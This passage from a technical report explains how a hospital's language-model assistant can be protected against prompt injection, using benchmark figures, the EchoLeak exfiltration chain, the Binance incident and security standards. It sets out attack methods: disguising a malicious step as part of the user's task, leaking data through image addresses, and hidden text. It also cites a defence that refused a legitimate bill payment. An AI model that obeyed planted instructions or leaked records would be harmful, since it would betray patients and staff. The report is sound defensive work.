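| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark text or repeat the request | Above 95% for each |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt to stop jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate fields | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
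| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 95%, or 76% without knowledge of the defence |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test, and Meta SecAlign let through a reported 2%. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

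Many successful texts presented the malicious step as something the user's task required. Repeating the task doesn't help against this, because the model treats the step as part of the task. These texts were also hard to filter because a note about a new office procedure, for example, looks harmless out of context, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of ordinary correspondence. Against StruQ, most attacks imitated text from the operator.

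Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends the hospital a referral letter gets no such feedback. But the hospital's main model is public, so the sender can download it, along with any filter that is also public, and practise on them, lacking only the hospital's adapter and standing rules. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and the hospital should use one for that purpose.

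### What models resisted in 2026

The best published results have improved greatly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for a benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan and also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

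Other tests used harder conditions. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran 1,024 web tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts on each, revising the attack after every failure. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 100 scenarios in which a tool's reply contained the attack. In one, the user was booking a tutoring session and the attacker wanted the model to record blood pressure readings. Sixteen AI agents shared notes on which attacks worked and had 320 attempts between them. The table gives the share of tasks on which an attack eventually succeeded.

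| Test | Attempts allowed | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, quoted by Schneier | 15 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| | 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | 64 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.7% |
| | 64 | GPT-5.5 | 65.2% |
| | 64 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 150, then 320 | Gemini 4 Argon | 13%, then 34% |
| | 150, then 320 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66%, then 90% |
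| | 150, then 320 | Kimi K3 | 95%, then 99% |
| | 150, then 320 | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% throughout |

In the two tests that include Sonnet 5, attacks succeeded against it 5.9% and 30.7% of the time. The second test allowed more attempts and tailored each attack to the model. Before tailoring, the same attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded on only 2.05% of tasks against Sonnet 5.

Kurakin and colleagues also showed that an attack's success depends on the attacking model's ability. Weaker models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, beat Gemini 4 Argon in at most 3.3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The 13% in the table came from using Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself. A model that looks safe today may therefore become easier to attack when a more capable model comes out.

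The openly published models did worst, which is a concern for the hospital. Its 70-billion-parameter model wasn't tested, but there is little reason to expect it to do better than Kimi K3. The attacks in the tests asked for harmless actions, which models may be less likely to refuse than harmful ones. Still, recording the wrong blood pressure on a ward would be dangerous.

Success also depends on the attacker's goal. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those that had to change something in an application. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the one the user wanted. On one set of tasks, these succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 32.4% of cases within three attempts, while attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal succeeded in 2.3%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 7.5%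 and 1.5%. At the hospital, such an attack might put the wrong dose in a summary. The attack needs no access to email or patient records, and a busy doctor could easily overlook the error.

The same model can also be much safer in one product than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

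Kurakin and colleagues mostly tested Gemini without the filters that Google normally uses with it. In a smaller test with the filters on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. In the main test, without the filters, its success rate against the same model was about 89%. The two tests also used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the filters, but it is large enough to suggest that they help.

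Some low attack success rates reflect problems with the test rather than the safety of the model. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models it tested without added defences. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2% because a spending limit had cut its runs short. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training-based defence, also tested an adaptive attack, but the attacking program mostly failed to find anything to learn from. *RAISED* rightly doesn't count this as evidence of safety, and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

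Jailbreaks also work better when they adapt to the model's refusals. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 jailbreak attempts on each of several leading models using fixed disguises such as ciphers and role play, and at most 0.2% worked. Attacks that rewrote the request after each refusal still succeeded, usually within one or two revisions.

### What nightly fine-tuning can undo

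StruQ, SecAlign and ranking all work through the model's weights, so the nightly adapter can weaken them. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning can weaken built-in protections in general. Few studies have directly measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects resistance to prompt injection, so the hospital can't assume that its adapter either preserves or destroys that resistance.

The nightly job is a plausible concern because it trains the model to continue patient notes, and nothing in those notes rewards the model for ignoring a planted instruction. Some notes may even train it to follow one. If a hidden instruction distorts a summary and a busy doctor signs it, that summary may enter the next night's training data.

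Even large developers sometimes release models that resist attacks less well than earlier versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw the two models' resistance to jailbreaks fall and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for putting this beneath a reassuring headline. These models went through far more training than a nightly adapter, so they show only that resistance can fall while a model improves in other ways.

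The morning safety tests on each department's adapter should therefore include jailbreak attempts and letters with planted instructions, some designed to make the summary slightly wrong. The tests should also include ordinary letters with harmless instructions to staff, to catch an adapter that has begun to refuse normal work or leave things out. Staff should run the same items on the base model and the previous adapter, and hold back a new adapter that does clearly worse than either.

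At 10,000 tokens a second, the server can read 300 test letters of 2,000 tokens each in about a minute, though writing the answers takes longer. An adaptive test on the scale that Kurakin and colleagues used, with 100 scenarios and up to 320 attempts at each, could take almost two hours for reading alone. The hospital could run the adaptive test monthly and whenever it changes the base model, the standing rules or the filter.

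If resistance keeps falling, staff can add examples of planted instructions, paired with correct answers, to the nightly training data, as StruQ does. They should use different examples for the morning test, or the adapter may pass because it has learned the test examples. A separate filter avoids the problem because the nightly job never changes the filter's weights.

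## Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Some instruction attacks will get past training and filters, so the rest of the platform has to keep a hijacked model from doing much harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, advises developers to plan on this basis. It describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but they may never be able to fix it completely in a language model. David C therefore recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the model can do. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

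### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An outsider can steal data through a model only if the model can read private data, is given untrusted text containing the outsider's instruction, and has a way to send data out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, although a hijacked model may still alter or delete data if it has tools for that. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains one of the main defences.

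The hospital's assistant has to read both patient records and outside letters, so the easiest thing to remove is its ability to send data out. Taking away its email tool isn't always enough. If an answer includes an image, the doctor's browser may fetch it from a web address that the model wrote, and that address can contain text from a patient's record. Whoever runs the website can then read the text in the site's log.

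### EchoLeak, from an email to a possible leak

In January 2025 the company Aim Security found such a route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work email and files. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack from published accounts:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text.
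2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the outsider.

The employee never has to click on anything. Microsoft had defences at several of these points, but the attack got around each one.

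| Step | Existing defence | What could have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email | None that excluded outside mail | Searching outside mail only when the user asks for it |
| The model reads the instructions | A filter, which missed the disguised wording | Nothing reliable |
| The answer includes the address | A link remover, which missed one link format | Allowing only plain text and links to approved sites |
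| The software loads the image | A list of approved sites, one of which could fetch pages from elsewhere | Loading no outside images, and approving no site that forwards requests |

The last column draws on suggestions that Reddy and Gujral did not test. They also expect that marking outside text will stop the model from following instructions in it, but adaptive attacks usually defeat such markings. The other measures are more dependable because they work even if the model follows the instructions in the email.

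Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The request carrying the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the customer's network monitoring could have missed it. A hospital that rents its assistant therefore needs the provider to restrict and log outgoing requests.

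### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. In September the attackers infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview. On October 20 they used that computer and the AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, and on one of them they found permission to deploy containers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that started the theft.

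Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool. Neither article explains what the tool normally did or how the attackers misused it, so nothing published so far shows that they used prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) notes that Binance's findings are preliminary.

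Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the new element in the attack. He also listed older problems, including reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. Whatever the flaw was, an AI tool should not let someone who controls one employee's computer take over a colleague's. Binance says it has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

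### Permissions, tools and approvals

Some assistants search documents through a service account that can open everything, and rely on the model to withhold what the user shouldn't see, which a hijacked model won't do. In a hospital, the search software should instead use the doctor's own login and remove anything the doctor can't open before passing the results to the model. A ward doctor may still be able to open hundreds of records, so the hospital should also limit each session to the patient whose record is on the screen.

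The NCSC article suggests an even stricter rule, which it credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The family doctor who wrote a referral letter can't search the hospital's records or send email from its accounts, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while it reads the letter.

Each tool should also do only what the job requires. The assistant could have a tool that sends a standard reply form to the practice listed in the patient's record, rather than one that sends any text to any address. The software would fill in the address, and the model couldn't change it. Similarly, the assistant could propose a change to a patient's record but leave a doctor to make it.

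A system can require a person to approve the riskiest actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three levels of approval. Reading unrestricted data needs none. Changing something in the user's own workspace needs a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and anything irreversible or visible to outsiders needs a second login factor. Tallam and Miller work at SentinelAI, a security company, but their proposal follows common practice in access control.

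If people have to approve too many actions, they click "yes" without reading. Suppose the hospital's 300 users each send 50 requests a day and one in ten needs approval. That makes 1,500 approvals a day, or five per person. If one attack a month reached this stage, only one approval in about 45,000 would involve an attack. If the hospital required approval only for messages to addresses outside its directory, perhaps one request in 500, there would be 30 approvals a day. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachments, since a hijacked model could describe them falsely.

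The hospital should log refused actions as well as completed ones. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get an instruction right, and David C notes that failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

### Planning before reading

A stronger defence is to fix the list of actions before any model reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations who recommend preventing assistants from solving arbitrary tasks. A programmer can write the list of actions once for standard jobs, but for other requests a model has to write it from the user's words alone.

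In 2023 Willison proposed using two models to limit what a hijacked model can do. A planning model sees the user's request and chooses the tools, but never reads documents. A reading model processes the documents, but has no tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction in the notes can't add a new action, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so that the planned action sends the document to the attacker.

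CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. It works in four steps:

1. **Plan.** The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program. When it needs information from a document, it calls the reading model and requires an answer in a fixed form, such as an email address.
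3. **Label.** The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, a written policy uses these labels to allow or refuse the action. The system can also ask the user for approval.

In the example, the address is labeled as coming from the notes. Under a policy that allows email only to trusted addresses, the system would block the message or ask the user about it. Willison also points out that the planning model never sees the documents. The hospital could therefore rent a powerful planning model and keep the reading model on its own server, as long as doctors' requests contained no patient details.

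### How much work CaMeL can still do

AgentDojo, the most common test for such defences, gives an assistant simulated tools for office work, banking, travel and Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and hides 35 malicious goals in data that the tools return. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the original tests, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of the tasks.

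Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but differ on how much is lost by using it. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), both written by developers of rival defences, report heavy losses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's original developers, tests it in systems where several assistants share the work.

| Source | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
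|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, on AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97, compared with 59 for SecureClaw |
| Ma and colleagues, on AgentDyn, a more open-ended test | Not informative, since it completed no tasks | 0 of 60 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, averages for five models | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without it, on separate industrial tasks |

Rivals have little reason to tune CaMeL well, but even the test involving its own developer found a large loss. Newer models lost less, with an average of 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also rated CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it lost the most ordinary tasks on four of the five models they tested.

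Most of the lost tasks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues needed a step that became clear only after the system had read something. If a referral letter says that the test results are in a second file, the system won't open that file unless the plan already included that step. Developers must also document every tool in detail, because the planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance. The problem grows with the length of the job. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo.

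AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the 12.9% average comes mostly from two older models. Because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies that check labels, their security results show only the benefit of separating planning from reading.

The labels have a known gap. Suppose a plan sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a patient's record mentions HIV. If the record doesn't mention it, the interpreter may label the "no" as harmless, although it reveals that HIV isn't in the record. Each leak may be tiny, but a program that repeats it could reveal more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, gives a sound guarantee for assistants that write their own programs.

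### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long job can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The hospital could, for example, require a doctor's approval before any message to an outsider. If some path through the plan skips the approval, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

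A system with several assistants needs a different fix. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating assistant asked a second for details of job applicants, then told a third to send a summary to a colleague. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction, which ended up in the message to the third assistant. That assistant treated the message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outsider, even though all three used CaMeL. The researchers' new version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between assistants separately, and no attack in their main test succeeded against it.

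To lose fewer tasks, ROPE lets the assistant change its plan as it works, but checks the source of sensitive values such as a payee or an email address. Each value must come from the user's request, an authenticated sender the user named, or a protected field in the user's own records. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE reduced successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%, while completed tasks fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. It still blocks some legitimate work. In one test, ROPE refused to let the assistant pay an electricity bill at the user's request because the account number appeared only in the bill.

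### One referral letter, two assistants

Suppose a referral letter for one patient contains a hidden instruction to send out another patient's record. A ward doctor asks the assistant to summarise the letter and confirm the appointment with the referring practice. The table compares how an assistant with broad powers and one that combines the designs above handle the request.

| Stage | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
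|---|---|---|
| Planning | One model receives the request, the letter and all the tools | A planning model sees only the request and plans a summary and a reply |
| Reading the letter | The model follows the hidden instruction | The reading model may follow it, but can only return a summary and a date |
| Finding the other record | A service account opens it | The plan has no such step, and the session covers only the current patient |
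| Sending | The model emails the record to the attacker | The software sends a standard form to the practice in the hospital's directory |
| What the doctor sees | A normal summary | A summary, perhaps with an odd sentence from the hidden text |

The protected assistant keeps the other record private even if one of these measures fails. If the planning model wrongly took the reply address from the letter, the policy would block the message because of the address's label. If the policy also failed, the attacker would receive only the appointment form, because the session can't open the other patient's record.

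The doctor's wording also matters, because "Do whatever this letter asks" lets the letter's author choose the actions. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini in the *AutoDojo* tests succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request was this open, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for two groups of more specific requests. The hospital could give doctors a button for each common job, with a plan that its programmers wrote and tested. This would also avoid most of CaMeL's lost tasks, since the wards need only a few kinds of document. A model would write plans only for unusual requests, and the hospital may decide that it doesn't need those.

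### When only the answer is false

None of these designs prevents a hidden instruction from changing the summary itself. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that still succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was entirely in the assistant's answer, which recommended a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the assistant sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the attacker exploited sensitive values that the user had let untrusted text supply.

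A wrong dose in a summary would belong to the first group. Tallam and Miller suggest checking answers with another model, but that check would have the same weaknesses as any other filter. Ordinary software can verify that every dose in the summary also appears in the letter or the patient's record. This catches a dose the model invented but not one it attached to the wrong drug.

The hospital can also remove text that a human reader wouldn't see, such as white type on a white page, before the letter reaches the model. For doses and allergies, the safest design shows the original passage beside the summary, so that the doctor checks one against the other before signing.

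## Testing the defences and judging the evidence

Before the hospital trusts these defences with patient records, it has to find out whether they work. Vendors will offer assurances and certificates, and the hospital can run its own tests, but some of this evidence shows much less than it seems to.

### From a claim to a test

Nobody can test the claim "the platform is secure", because no single result would show it to be false. Suppose a vendor says that its filter stops prompt injection. The hospital could assess this in five steps:

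1. State the claim precisely. For example, "no referral letter can make the assistant send patient data to an address outside the hospital's directory."
2. Name the attacker. Here it is an outsider who can download the public base model, doesn't know the hospital's standing rules, and can send one letter a day for a year. A good result against this person shows nothing about a dishonest administrator.
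3. Choose a test that could refute the claim. Reading the filter's manual could not. Asking outsiders to write hostile letters could, as long as staff watch the outgoing traffic as well as the answers, since a hijacked assistant may still return a normal summary.
4. Fix the number of attempts and the pass mark before starting. People who have already seen a bad result find it easy to explain away.
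5. Repeat the test after every change to the model or the software around it.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence that a defence works to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | What the vendor is willing to promise | Anything the vendor leaves out | "Up to 98%" of normal speed, from tests in which the loss reached 7.5% |
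| Document review | That a rule or procedure exists | Whether it works | A policy of deleting prompts, with no search for leftover copies |
| Standard test set | Resistance to known attacks | New attacks | Meta SecAlign let through a reported 2% of fixed attacks |
| Adaptive test by outsiders | Resistance to people who know the defence, for a stated effort | More skilled or patient attackers | The same defence let through 96% of adaptive attacks |
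| Mathematical guarantee | A limit that no attack can exceed | Anything outside its assumptions | Differential privacy at epsilon 2 per note |

A privacy guarantee is the strongest evidence only while its assumptions hold. A limit on leakage per note gives little protection to a patient with ten notes, and a bug in the training software can remove that protection for everyone.

The ranking applies only to evidence that a defence works. One working attack is enough to refute a claim, whoever finds it. Vendor statements also deserve more trust when they go against the vendor's interests. AMD gains nothing by announcing that it won't fix the memory-bus attacks, so buyers can believe it.

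### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts at an attack and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

When an attack never succeeds in a test, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate were higher, a test with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time.

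A 1% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or 63% for 100 attempts at 1%. The next table assumes the highest true rate consistent with a test in which no attack succeeded.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 real attempts | Chance of a success in 365 real attempts |
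|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 31% |
| 21,300 | 0.014% | 1.4% | 5% |

To show that the risk from one letter a day is below 5% a year, the hospital would need about 21,300 attempts without a success. Its server could process that many 2,000-token letters in a little over an hour, but nobody is likely to write 21,300 distinct attacks. Where possible, the hospital should rely on ordinary software, such as a rule that fills in the recipient's address, because testers can check it far more thoroughly than a model's behaviour.

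If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. A test that allows one success needs 473 attempts to support the same 1% limit. The hospital has to choose that larger test before testing begins, because adding attempts after a failed test gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten letters and made 30 versions of each. If all the versions of a letter succeed or fail together, the test really contains ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26%. For versions that are only partly alike, a common approximation of the effective number of attempts is

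n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the total number of attempts, m is the number of versions per letter, and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 letters count as about 44 attempts, for an upper limit of almost 7%.

### Why a fixed test makes a defence look better

These calculations apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker drops attacks that fail and improves those that come close, so the attacks a system faces are not a random sample. Developers can also tune a defence to a public test set, or accidentally train a model on it. A defence can therefore score almost perfectly on fixed attacks and then fail against adaptive ones.

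The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reached similar conclusions from its experiments on hijacking AI agents. It found that red teaming, in which people act as attackers, can reveal new weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks. It also recommends trying each attack more than once. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate in its experiments from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

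The center also advises looking at results for each task as well as the average. Suppose attacks on 100 tasks succeed 1% of the time overall. The success rate might be 1% on every task, or attacks might always succeed on one task and never on the other 99. In the second case, an attacker who finds the weak task needs only one attempt. That is a serious risk despite the low average if the task is emailing a patient's record.

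NIST recommends red-teaming competitions, in which people attack real models and defences, to test how well the defences work. The hospital can't run a large competition, but it can hire two outside testers for a week and give them the base model, the filter and a description of the other defences. Each attempt will build on the last, so the attempts won't be independent and the 3-divided-by-n rule won't apply. The report should state the effort, for example "no success by two testers in five days", along with what the testers knew and which tools they used.

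### Two standards for AI platforms

The hospital can use published standards instead of inventing every requirement itself. When a vendor presents a certificate, the hospital should check which clauses were mandatory and how the assessor tested them.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, closely fits the hospital's server. It requires the platform to keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit, stop tenants from using each other's share of an accelerator, and be able to resume training after a fault or attack. The platform must also block remote access to accounts with root privileges, which give full control of the machine, so the hospital's vendor would need a more limited account for remote support.

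Several stronger protections are only recommendations. They include separating tenants in hardware, tying decryption to a particular accelerator, protecting the connection between processor and accelerator, and detecting attacks on the model. A supplier could meet every mandatory clause on tenant separation with software alone.

ETSI also recommends isolating prompts, data and reasoning from one another to prevent injection, and suggests doing this with separate processes or hardware channels. But an ordinary language model receives its instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, so separating them outside the model doesn't solve the problem.

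The security requirements have no test procedures or pass marks, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same server. The threat analysis comes unchanged from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which predates EchoLeak and the 2025 attacks on the memory bus. A platform that meets the standard may therefore be vulnerable to both.

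China's counterpart is GB/T 45958-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), in force since February 2026. It sets out security functions for the platform's resources, scheduling and application support. It also divides duties among the providers of the platform, data, model and applications, which could help the hospital write its vendor contract. The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended. Its table of contents lists no chapter on test methods.

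### What China's service and data standards measure

China's standard for generative AI services contains more actual testing. GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since November 2025. Its suggested assessment includes these pass marks:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
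| The same, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks are mostly kinds of harmful content, such as discrimination, false information and violations of privacy. A model can give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A model that really refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would pass the 300-question test by chance about one time in ten. With a 95% refusal rate and independent failures, someone who asked 14 such questions would still have about an even chance of getting an answer to at least one.

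GB/T 45654 requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, but the assessor checks this by reading documents and logs, without attempting an attack. A vendor's certificate under the standard is therefore no evidence that its model resists hidden instructions.

Two other clauses suit the hospital well, although the standard covers services offered to the public and the hospital's assistant serves only staff. Providers must separate training from serving, physically or logically, and reassess the model after important updates. The standard's list of definitions doesn't cover what makes an update important. The hospital should treat every new adapter as an important update, since one night's training can weaken the model's defences.

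GB/T 45652-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the hospital's 50,000 patient notes. Assessors look mainly at records, logs and samples of data. In a manual sample of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be free of risky content, so a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 bad items. For fine-tuning data, a further sample of at least 1,000 items or 10% must contain no known risks. Even if a sample of 1,000 is clean, about 0.3% of the full set, or 150 of the hospital's notes, could still be bad.

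Making deleted data unrecoverable is optional, and so is finding and removing poisoned data, which are samples planted to make the model misbehave. None of the checks tests the trained model for memorised records, so the hospital could meet the whole standard and still have an adapter that repeats patients' details.

### Optional tests for accelerator chips

The hospital could learn more from T/CSAC 024-2025, the Cybersecurity Association of China's *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), but only if it asks for the optional results. This association standard took effect in May 2026 and uses 应 for requirements that count towards the verdict and 宜 for recommendations that don't.

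| Counts towards the verdict | Recommended only |
|---|---|
| A way to close debugging ports, and a login for using them | An identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust |
| No serious firmware flaw that has been public for over six months | Checking firmware each time the chip starts |
| Checks on firmware updates, and a block on older versions | Encrypting models and datasets with keys derived from one protected by hardware |
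| Protected storage on the chip for keys | A TEE for models and user data during processing |
| Alarms or logs for power, link and firmware faults | Resistance to side-channel and fault-injection attacks |

A chip can therefore meet the standard without model encryption or a TEE, and the hospital can't tell from "Compliant with T/CSAC 024-2025" on a data sheet whether the chip has either.

The optional tests are demanding. In the side-channel test, the assessor records the chip's power use or electromagnetic signals at least 100,000 times while the chip uses its root key, then looks for signs of the key. The manufacturer has to tell the assessor exactly when and where the operation takes place, an advantage that an outside attacker may lack. But random noise averages out as recordings accumulate, so an attacker with a million recordings could detect a signal about a third as strong as the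 weakest one detectable with 100,000.

In the fault-injection test, the assessor disturbs the chip's voltage, frequency or temperature at least 10,000 times during start-up to see whether the chip skips its security checks. If no attempt succeeds, and the attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,300 attempts on average, or about nine hours if each took ten seconds including the restart.

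The test for a TEE includes attempts to read its memory through the operating system, the hypervisor or a physical probe. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop physical attacks on the memory bus, so passing a serious probe test would be unusually good evidence of a chip's security. The hospital should ask the vendor for the full report on clauses 5.1(c), 5.1(d), 5.7(b) and 5.7(c), including who ran the tests and which kinds of attack they tried. For the rest of the server, the Global Computing Consortium's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (2025) covers TEE platforms specifically.

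### Lists of risks, attacks and controls

Other catalogues help with planning but don't show that a particular platform is safe. OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks in applications built on language models. Developers can use it to check a design for gaps. MITRE ATLAS describes the techniques attackers use against AI systems and includes case studies, so it is more useful to testers planning a realistic attack.

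NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, lists general security controls for computer systems, and its overlays select and adapt them for particular uses. The AI overlays now come under NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The plans include generative AI and AI agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A January discussion draft by NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, so it is a poor fit for the hospital, whose model writes text.

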